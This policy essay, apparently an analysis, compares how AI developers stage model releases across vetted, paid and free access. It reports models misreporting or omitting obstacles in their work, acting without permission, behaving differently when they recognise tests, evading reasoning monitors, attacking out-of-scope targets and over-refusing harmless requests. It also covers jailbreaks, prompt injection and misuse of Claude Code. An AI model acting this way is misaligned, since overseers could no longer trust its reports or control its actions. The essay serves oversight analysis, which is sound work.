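Some security specialists need help with work that the public version refuses. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce Astra's cyber refusals only for people it had separately approved for its Daybreak Red programme. It said this group was smaller and that it had tightened access to the more permissive settings. Approval covers a particular field and purpose. OpenAI continues to monitor the work and still limits the most dangerous kinds of help.

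OpenAI sells one version of the model to anyone with a Plus subscription and withholds a version that refuses less from most security professionals. Because the underlying model is the same, the objection that OpenAI is being inconsistent has some merit. But the arrangement, which Anthropic also uses for Fable and Mythos, makes sense as long as the public version's safeguards hold.

The jailbreak regressions weaken that defence. A subscriber who gets past the refusals and other safeguards has nearly the same access as a Daybreak Red member, without the background check. Approval is strict, but an attacker would have no reason to apply if jailbreaking the public version were easier. OpenAI's case for selling Astra therefore depends more on the classifiers and monitoring around the model than on how carefully the company selects Daybreak Red members.

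### What separates the two models

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short on staying within its instructions and telling the truth about its work. The risk ratings can't explain why OpenAI withheld that model and released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is at the top of the company's scale for cybersecurity and rated higher than any earlier product for self-improvement. A high rating obliges the company to add safeguards.

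OpenAI's account of its safety process helps explain why that kind of failure was decisive. In November, OpenAI wrote that it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. Once a model has broader access, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. A model that uses outside services without permission can do more damage on a customer's computer than in a sandbox. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

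If OpenAI followed its September plan to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, GPT-6.2 Astra and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra share a base model and differ mainly in their later training. Reinforcement learning can plausibly fix faults such as acting without permission. A grader that checks only whether a task is finished gives the same score whether or not the model asked permission, but one that also checks for permission can teach the model to ask.

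The same training could also teach a model to behave well only when a task looks like a test. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, so better results than GPT-6.1's would not show whether it behaves well in general or only when tested. Records from real use would be stronger evidence, particularly those from long tasks where nobody was likely to check the details.

The public evidence suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra stays within limits better than GPT-6.1 Astra. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which suggests that OpenAI fixed whatever had gone wrong in GPT-6.1, but not that it improved on the standard GPT-6 Astra set in September. The UK institute's results give some reason to doubt that this standard was high enough.

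The case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker on how honestly the model reports its work. GPT-6.1 Astra was dishonest about what it had and hadn't done. GPT-6.2 Astra is, in OpenAI's words, "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra was. An omission is usually less serious than a false statement, and the problem may be much rarer in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6.1 Astra. But a user who never learns that a task ran into trouble can be just as misled. In September, OpenAI decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's launch partly because of a related fault, but on November 17 it evidently judged this regression acceptable.

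Giving up a planned flagship is expensive, so the September decision is good evidence that OpenAI has a minimum standard for release and will sometimes enforce it. How strict that standard is remains unknown. The company compared GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment with that of GPT-6 Astra, which helps customers decide whether to upgrade. To show that it had fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, it would need to publish that model's results on the same tests of scope, permission and reporting. Those results would help attackers little, since nobody outside OpenAI can use the model.

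## Disclosure at Google, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google, Meta and xAI among twelve developers with a published safety policy. But having a policy does not guarantee that people can read about a model's risks when they start using it. In spring 2025, Google's most capable model was on the market for at least two weeks without a safety report.

### Google's critical levels and alerts

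Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each CCL as the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one, Google must write a safety case, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before a public release.

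Google sets an alert threshold below each CCL. It runs its full assessments at intervals, so a model could pass a CCL between two of them, and the threshold marks the point at which this becomes possible. In an invented example, if a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on some test and scores rise by about 10 points between assessments, an alert at 70 would give Google time to prepare.

When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and writes a response plan. If Google decides that the CCL is still distant and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Moving the threshold is reasonable if a test proves too easy, but this option means that an alert does not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

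An alert can also remain in place for a long time. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of that model card by the archive ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it and had greater cyber capabilities than its predecessor. Both models had the same public rating (alert reached, CCL not reached), so the rating did not show the increase.

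### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that the company still had not published a model card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google later published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), but in the version updated on May 9 it promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google decides when a preview ends, so this rule lets it choose how long the public uses a model before the details come out. In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed an open letter, released by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its summit pledge.

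The delay matters more because this model was the first to set off Google's cyber alert, and its earliest users had no public document to check for such a warning.

Google's reporting later became more detailed. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* described Google's published biology and chemistry tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. Google put its results for a later model in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

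### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google sold Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which tests several hypotheses at once, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. This time it published the model card at launch, on August 1, 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL), so it added safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done in May and OpenAI in July.

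The decision rested mainly on expert opinion. Eight experts from Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web search with some parts of an attack. Google did not publish the estimates.

Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test that Google reported. It often answered open-ended questions in more detail than they did, but it did not consistently get through all the key steps of an attack. Google did not ask open-ended questions about chemical weapons and left that subject to its outside testers.

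This is weaker evidence than a trial with novices, especially since the CCL concerns attackers with few resources. The outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. These errors ease concern about beginners, who might follow bad instructions, more than concern about people with enough training to correct them. Google did not name these testers, and it released the model while they were still working.

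Google's safeguards block dangerous answers and limit how much each customer can use the model. An automated system later reviews conversations and passes suspicious ones to people, who can close an account. This review can't stop the first harmful answer, but Google argues that building a weapon would take many exchanges over a long period, which would give the reviewers several chances to notice.

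The card also compares Deep Think with Gemini 2.5 Pro on everyday safety, marking improvements in green and regressions in red, which makes regressions easier to spot than in most developers' cards. Deep Think was better at avoiding harmful text, but its score for following instructions while staying safe fell by 9.9%, partly because it refused some harmless requests.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), two days after OpenAI confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Google first gave Argon to security specialists in its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* attributed the restriction to the model's advanced cyber capabilities and Google's concern that it might fall into the wrong hands. In July, Google had also limited a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber,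 to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026).

The first users needed vetting because they got a more permissive version. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google planned to give Argon to trusted defenders and its own teams "without cyber guardrails". Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organisations must use the models only for defence and research, limit access to their security teams, and keep track of which employees use the models.

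Before a wider release, Google wanted to improve its protection against misuse and against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in material it reads. It also wanted better monitoring for misalignment and stronger sandboxes, both of which protect people from the model itself. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* connected these measures to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

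Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for testing models before release. The next customers in line for access were paying developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month AI Ultra plan.

#### The safety report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so the first defenders had the model before the report was public. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to a general audience on October 13. Google's framework lets it skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk. A version without cyber guardrails would be hard to call low-risk, even if only trusted testers could use it.

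The report is 217 pages long, and a separate model card is 14. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the main finding, which is that Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" three thresholds. Two are the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the third concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and avoid oversight.

Read literally, the biology finding for Argon is weaker than the 2025 finding for Deep Think. Google could not rule out that Deep Think had *reached* the weapons CCL, but it said the far more capable Argon might be *approaching* it. Google may have learned from better tests that the danger was further away than it had feared. It had also rewritten several of its CCLs, including this one. The table compares the old and new versions of three of them.

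| Level | Deep Think card, August 2025 | Framework, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Helps attackers with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties | Helps attackers with few or moderate resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Faster AI research | Can speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, or has done so | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
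| Avoiding oversight | A critical level | A "tracked" level, with almost the same definition |

The new weapons level covers better-equipped attackers, which should make it easier for a model to reach. But the level also depends on expected harm, which includes how likely an attack is as well as how much the model would help. Outsiders can't tell whether Deep Think would meet the new definition or whether Argon would meet the old one.

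The AI research level is now harder to check because it no longer includes the example of a doubling. Anthropic, by contrast, adopted a doubling as its measure in August. In the headings of its report, Google concludes that AI research had not accelerated significantly overall and that humans remained involved, although AI had begun to automate some parts.

Google introduced tracked levels for dangers that are significant but not severe, which cover some risks that might otherwise fall outside its framework. However, it also moved an ability related to avoiding oversight, which it had called critical in 2025, to this lower tier, where a release doesn't require a safety case. The change already matters because Argon might be approaching this level.

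#### What outsiders made of it

thezvi welcomed the length of the report but often could not tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of choosing its comparisons selectively. On some measures it compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro and on others with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, which let Argon win each time. A reader who wants to know whether Argon is riskier than the last model needs the same comparison throughout.

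He also found that Argon recognised tests much more often than its predecessors. In one case, it reasoned that it must not hijack a compiler (a program that turns code into a form computers can run) because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reason might not apply when Argon thought nobody was watching. Argon could often get past monitors that read its reasoning, although doing so made it worse at hard tasks. Google says it avoids training its models directly against these monitors so that the models' reasoning stays informative.

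*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considered the April update an improvement but objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may take into account that another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause but must publicly admit when it uses it, whereas Google treats the comparison as one ordinary consideration among several. If several developers reason this way, the least careful of them could lower the standard for all.

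### xAI

People were already using Grok 4 in July 2025, when Google included it in the benchmark results for Deep Think. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives August 20 as its last update. It divides the dangers into malicious use and loss of control, which roughly match misuse and misalignment. xAI was most concerned about biology. It also described the model's cyber ability as stronger than that of earlier models and included a third party's test of it.

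The framework xAI published that August based its thresholds on how a model behaved with safeguards in place, whereas Google's and OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model could do without them. To be released, an xAI model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. It also needed a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure.

These numbers are easy to check, unlike "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimize". But a refusal rate doesn't measure how dangerous the answers would be, so a harmless model and a very dangerous one could get the same score. A model within the limit could also be vulnerable to a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The limit on lying also seems too lenient, since a model that lies in 49%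 of cases would pass.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, reused Grok 4's refusal tests, which makes the two models easier to compare. xAI concluded that its safeguards could "curtail a majority of the risk". That could mean nearly all of it or barely more than half.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, keeps the two categories of danger. It also assesses what the model can do in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, under a newer framework. By the end of September, the company had reached Grok 4.7. Hindustan Times reported that this model tied with Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 68% on CWE-bench v1, a test of fixing security flaws. OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Fixing a flaw is different from exploiting it, so the tie does not put Grok 4.7 at that level, but it is a good reason to want a cyber rating for Grok 4.7 itself and not only for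 the April model.

The table compares what Google and xAI published for three of these models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 4 Argon | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | At launch | After vetted users got access | Last updated weeks after people began using the model |
| Thresholds | Weapons and cyber alerts reached | Possibly approaching two critical levels and one tracked level | Limits on answers to restricted requests and on dishonesty |
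| Compared with | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.8 Flash, depending on the measure | Earlier models, for cyber ability |
| Outside tests | Yes, by unnamed groups, still under way at launch | Yes, for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation | Yes, for cybersecurity |

### Meta

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, rates a model by how much it would contribute to a specific catastrophe. If a model would help significantly without making the catastrophe possible, Meta rates it high and does not release it. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta rates it critical and stops development. As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's policy, which allows the sale of High and Critical models with enough safeguards. But "uniquely" is a demanding condition, because a model may not meet it if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

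In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Muse succeeded Meta's Llama series. Zuckerberg was suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and the delay gives him some support because Meta held back a product without an agreement to do so. But "safety and security" could refer to misuse, the model's own behaviour or the theft of its weights. Outsiders would need to know which of these worried Meta, and what it measured before and after the delay, to judge whether the risk had risen.

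Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* found a similar problem in eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Such documents open a model to public scrutiny, but the evidence that matters most to the release decision can stay inside the company.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Google could keep Argon from most people while it improved the safeguards, but it gave up that option with the Gemma 4 family of models by letting anyone download the weights. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced the models on April 2 and presented them as suited to complex reasoning, writing code offline and working as agents. Google built them from the same research as Gemini 3 and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and share them.

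Once a model's weights are published, nobody can stage access to it. Google can release a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have, monitor how they use them or close their accounts. Its framework warns that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards trained into a model. The residual risk of an open model is therefore close to the risk of the same model without safeguards. The framework still allows Google to publish the weights of a model that has reached a CCL if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

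A developer can prepare for this by testing the worst case before release. In 2025, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to estimate what an attacker could make of it. OpenAI reused that estimate when it later adapted the model to classify content. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the adaptation added no biological or cybersecurity data. This reason is sound because the worst-case test already allowed for an attacker adding such data. But the estimate reflects the training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and people with better methods will still be able to download the same weights.

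## What staging by free, paid and vetted access controls

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI began bringing GPT-6 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got GPT-6 Sol. People on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, got a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. Paying customers got access only a day earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*.

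A developer can give free users the same model later, or give them a different model. In October, OpenAI mostly gave them a different model. One day is too short to discover much about a model, so any protection from the arrangement came from the difference between Sol and Luna.

That difference is large in cybersecurity. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese-language report on OpenAI's system card, gives scores of 82.62% for Sol and 44.66% for Luna on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so by its own scale Luna, the free model, still needs serious safeguards. Luna was less likely than Sol to get around a restriction after a warning in a test environment, doing so in 15.9% of cases to Sol's 28%. It was slightly more vulnerable to instructions hidden in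 material it read, failing about 4.2% of the time to Sol's 2.9%.

### How Luna got worse

On October 29, OpenAI updated Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae (2026) reported that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model free users had in August. Its health scores fell too.

The update reached free users, Go subscribers and people who use ChatGPT without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they run out of GPT-6 messages. So free users got the less accurate version first, and most paying customers never had to use it.

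The table adds the August scores from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for that month's models. HealthBench tests answers to health questions, and its Professional version covers questions from clinicians. OpenAI developed a newer test, MentalHealthBench, with more than 80 licensed experts. According to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), it covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

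| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, October 7 | GPT-6 Luna, October 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | Not in the August card | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Luna seems to have got steadily worse on the main HealthBench test since August, though the first drop is doubtful because OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. In August, it subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and added points at the same rate for shorter answers.

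Luna's answers averaged 1,567 characters in August, 3,361 on October 7 and 2,970 on October 29. If OpenAI kept the same length adjustment, the raw scores were 50.7, about 58.5 and about 54.0. The October 7 model therefore scored higher than its predecessor before the adjustment, but the length penalty removed the whole gain. Whether it was worse depends on how much a reader minds long answers. The October 29 model scored lower than the October 7 model with or without the adjustment, so shorter answers can't fully explain that drop.

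#### Is the drop larger than noise?

A model's average test score would change somewhat if the developer used different questions or the model gave different answers. The standard error estimates the size of that variation. For the new version's MentalHealthBench score, it is about 0.97 points.

The score dropped by 3.05 points, but both the older and newer scores are uncertain. If each has a standard error of 0.97 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.97 multiplied by the square root of two, or about 1.37. The drop is about 2.2 times that. With no real change, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in 40 comparisons. A 95% interval for the true drop runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 points, so the model probably did get worse, but by an uncertain amount.

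OpenAI could narrow this range by comparing the two versions question by question. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared variation.

The main HealthBench drop is smaller, at 2.2 points, but the test has 5,000 conversations. Even if scores on individual conversations had a standard deviation of 50 points, each average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of about 1.0 points, and the drop would be more than twice that.

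All five scores fell, which strengthens the case a little, but less than five independent results would, because the HealthBench variants share questions. The six measures of factual error probably overlap as well. OpenAI produced them in August by counting errors in two ways on each of three sets of prompts.

Standard errors don't account for mistakes in how a developer runs a test. In September, OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because of such a mistake. Standard errors also don't measure how much a drop matters. Luna may have lost points for leaving out a useful detail or for giving dangerous advice, and the average is the same either way. It would help to know which, because more than 1.2 billion people, including free users, use ChatGPT each week.

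#### Younger users

OpenAI began publishing separate tests for users under 18 in August. Those tests mainly measured the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules, in conversations chosen to be difficult and without the product's extra safeguards. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on users under 18.

Scores like this are easy to misread when they are close to 1. In an invented example, a fall from 0.98 to 0.90 looks like a loss of 8%, but failures rise fivefold, from 2 in 100 to 10 in 100. A reader also needs to know how many conversations were run. If OpenAI ran 100, the 95% interval for that increase would be about 1 to 15 percentage points. With 1,000, it would be about 6 to 10.

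The stricter rules help only if OpenAI knows a user is young. It places people in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the company doesn't verify ages.

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, tested ChatGPT's age estimate with accounts registered to adults. Over a week, its testers sent 982 prompts with signs that the user was a teenager, including some that stated the user was 13. The Indian Express reported in *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* that ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen version. The wider study used both free and paid accounts. Payment does not establish a user's age either, since a parent may be paying.

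In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra followed the limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. Free users did not get this improvement because they had no access to Astra. Later, they also had to wait for GPT-6.2's better teen protections.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

Staged release originally meant publishing larger versions of a model over time, and had little to do with subscriptions. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. It published a small version first, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

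Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that time between versions would let the company and outside researchers study how people used each model and work on ways to detect its text. The delay could also give other people time to prepare. But because OpenAI was publishing the weights, it could not undo a release, only withhold the next version.

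When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let approved applicants send requests to the model over the internet. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) made the general case for this approach. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can limit what people do with it and change those limits later, and users can't remove them by altering the model. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) placed staged release on a scale between fully closed and fully open, and pointed out that each position has drawbacks. More closed systems are easier to control but harder for outsiders to study.

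In the releases of 2026, developers keep the weights, as Shevlane recommended, and widen access in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The biggest change is in how they choose who gets access next. In 2019, anyone could download whichever version was out, but now how early a person gets access often depends on a subscription.

### What happens at each stage

Staging can reduce risk by keeping a model from people who would misuse it and by exposing faults while few people are affected. The second works only if the developer looks for faults and is willing to stop the rollout if it finds them.

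| Stage | What the developer checks | What it can learn | What could stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employment | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | A failed safety review |
| Vetted partners | Identity, employer and purpose | What skilled people can do with it, and how well safeguards hold up | A serious weakness that partners or government testers find |
| Paid plans | Whether a payment goes through | Common faults, demand and some real misuse | A serious fault, or too little computing power |
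| Free plans | At most an account, and nothing for people who aren't signed in | Rare faults | There is no wider stage, so the developer can only change or withdraw the model |

OpenAI treated release outside the company as a single stage in the safety reviews it described in November. That process does not require a separate review when a model moves from paid plans to the free plan.

#### The GPT-5.6 preview

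OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is a better example of staging access for safety. On June 26, the company gave the models to a small group of partners that the US government had vetted. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said that OpenAI believed "in broad access" and planned a general release within weeks. In the preview's system card, OpenAI promised to continue testing and to coordinate with partners until then.

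CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, also evaluated the models. After about two weeks, OpenAI released all three to the public. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reported that the White House had signalled it was comfortable with the release, though an official stressed that the company did not need permission. OpenAI did not want such vetting to become the long-term default.

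The preview vetted its participants, used an outside tester and ended with a decision on release, but OpenAI published no standard for that decision. If the testers had found a jailbreak that worked a tenth of the time, outsiders could not have predicted whether OpenAI would delay the release. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi judged the largest model substantially better than GPT-5.5 but still short of Anthropic's Mythos, so the vetting wasn't reserved for the industry's most capable model.

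#### How much a small group can reveal

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a developer needs roughly as many conversations as three divided by the fault's rate. A fault that occurs once in 100 conversations will probably appear within 300, while one that occurs once in a million needs about 3 million.

Suppose 1,000 partners each have 50 conversations a day for two weeks. In those 700,000 conversations, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about an even chance of appearing at all, and someone would still have to notice it. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation in a week, the same fault occurs about 1,200 times. A small preview is therefore a good way to find common faults but not rare ones, however carefully the developer runs it.

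The people in a preview also differ from those who get access later. A vetted security company has little reason to misuse its access, so two weeks without incident among such partners is weak evidence of how criminals would behave. Teams hired to break the safeguards provide better evidence because they act more like the people the developer is worried about.

For a staged release to reveal a problem, the developer also has to measure the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, because it flattered people too much. One user reported that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI later said it had given too much weight to immediate ratings, such as those from the thumbs-up button. A longer release to a small group would not have helped if the company had judged the update by those ratings, since people often like flattery.

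Online experiments are a more informative way to stage a release. The developer gives the new version to some users while the rest keep the old one, then compares the two groups. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test using simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on that subject in its online experiments. It planned to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

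If a developer chooses at random which users get a new model, any later difference between the groups probably comes from the model. Releasing to subscribers first doesn't support that conclusion, because subscribers may be older than free users, use the model more for work and ask fewer personal questions. A model could do well with them for a month and still have a fault that mainly affects lonely teenagers on the free plan.

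### Is paid-first release a safeguard?

There is a reasonable case that releasing a model to paying subscribers before free users makes the release safer. Fewer people have the model at first, so any fault harms fewer people. Subscribers leave a payment record, which can help the company recognise a returning banned customer or help the police find someone. The developer also has some time to repair the safeguards before the largest group gets access.

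Payment probably works best against casual misuse. Someone who wants to see whether a chatbot will write something vile may not pay to find out, but a fee is much less of an obstacle to a criminal who expects to make money. If a hypothetical subscription costs $20 and the company closes the account after 1,000 jailbreak attempts, the fee adds two cents per attempt. The attacker may also be using a stolen card, in which case the payment record identifies the wrong person.

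In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding product, against about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude Code was not part of the free plan, but restricting it to paying customers did not keep the group out. Anthropic identified and closed accounts by detecting what the group was doing.

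The timing of OpenAI's releases fits a commercial explanation better than a safety one. In September, it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in its work and coding products, again limiting Sol to subscribers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rolling them out in phases "to maintain service stability". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented the two models as a way to spread the benefits of Astra more cheaply.

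Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* lists Sol's developer prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 20 times Luna's $0.10 and $0.50. A gap this wide is a good reason not to give Sol to everyone for free, even though prices are not the same as OpenAI's costs. Plus and Pro users also drop to Luna when they use up their GPT-6 messages. That switch is clearly about usage, because their identity and payment details haven't changed.

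OpenAI's treatment of Go subscribers also suggests that traceability does not explain the order of release. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it left out the free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Go subscribers have payment records just as Plus subscribers do, so a release ordered by traceability would have included them with the other paid plans.

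OpenAI has also removed some limits that would make free use safer. In August, it gave free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, though it kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools (Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model*). Someone looking for a jailbreak in text could therefore keep trying without paying. Since people can use GPT-6 Luna without signing in, OpenAI's case for releasing a model rated High can't depend on tracing its users.

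The order of release still affects safety. Because of it, most anonymous users have a model that does about half as well as Sol on ExploitBench. A decision made to save money can therefore keep a dangerous skill from some people who would misuse it. But this protection depends on Sol costing more to run than Luna. If the costs became equal, OpenAI would have a reason to give Sol to free users, whether or not the safeguards had improved.

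No developer seems to have published rates of misuse by plan, the evidence most needed to assess this argument. A useful measure would be confirmed cases per million conversations on free and paid plans that use the same model. Raw counts of banned accounts would mislead, because free plans have more users and companies may monitor some plans more closely. The result of even a fair comparison is hard to predict, because free users may attempt more casual misuse, while the most damaging attempts may come from people who pay for a stronger model.

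### How vetted programmes differ

Access through a vetted programme depends on who the user is and what they want to do. OpenAI uses such a programme for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model. Researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla considered high-severity. It also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports these results and OpenAI's decision to raise the model's cyber rating to Critical.

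OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected security partners, companies' security teams and trusted defenders. For high-risk tools in its Daybreak Red programme, it also accepts connections only from approved network addresses. Unlike the background check, this protects against stolen passwords, because a thief would still have to connect through an approved network. It does not stop a dishonest employee who is already on that network.

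| | Paid plan | Vetted programme |
|---|---|---|
| How people get in | They pay | They apply or the developer invites them, and it approves them |
| What the developer knows | Payment details and past use | Identity, employer and intended work |
| What they get | The public model, with its usual refusals | A model that refuses less in an approved field |
| Who is left out | People who can't or won't pay | People who can't prove that they are legitimate, or who work outside the approved fields |
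| Main weakness | Attackers can pay too | Approved users can lie, turn dishonest or lose control of an account |

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its vetted access to later Mythos models similarly depend on an applicant's identity and purpose. But the US government's first approval for Mythos 5 to return in June covered only American organisations, so a foreign company with the same defensive purpose had to wait.

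Purpose is the hardest of these to check. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 told the model they worked for a legitimate security company. A model in a conversation can't easily test that claim, but a vetting team can ask for a company registration or call the supposed employer. The vetting team can then check whether users do what they said they would. For example, a user approved to test their own website has no good reason to scan a hospital's.

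Vetting also does little about misalignment, because an honest user can still cause damage if a permissive model attacks something outside its assignment. In a test with tempting targets outside the assignment, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Failures fell from about 1 in 18 to about 1 in 1,400. OpenAI also monitors the model continuously for misaligned behaviour, a sensible precaution when its users are allowed to do dangerous work.

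Careful vetting also turns away honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten are criminals. If the developer rejects nine of the criminals and a fifth of the honest applicants, it turns away 1,998 honest people, or 222 for each criminal it stops. That may well be justified for a model that can write attacks on the Linux kernel, but it would be unreasonable for one that drafts emails.

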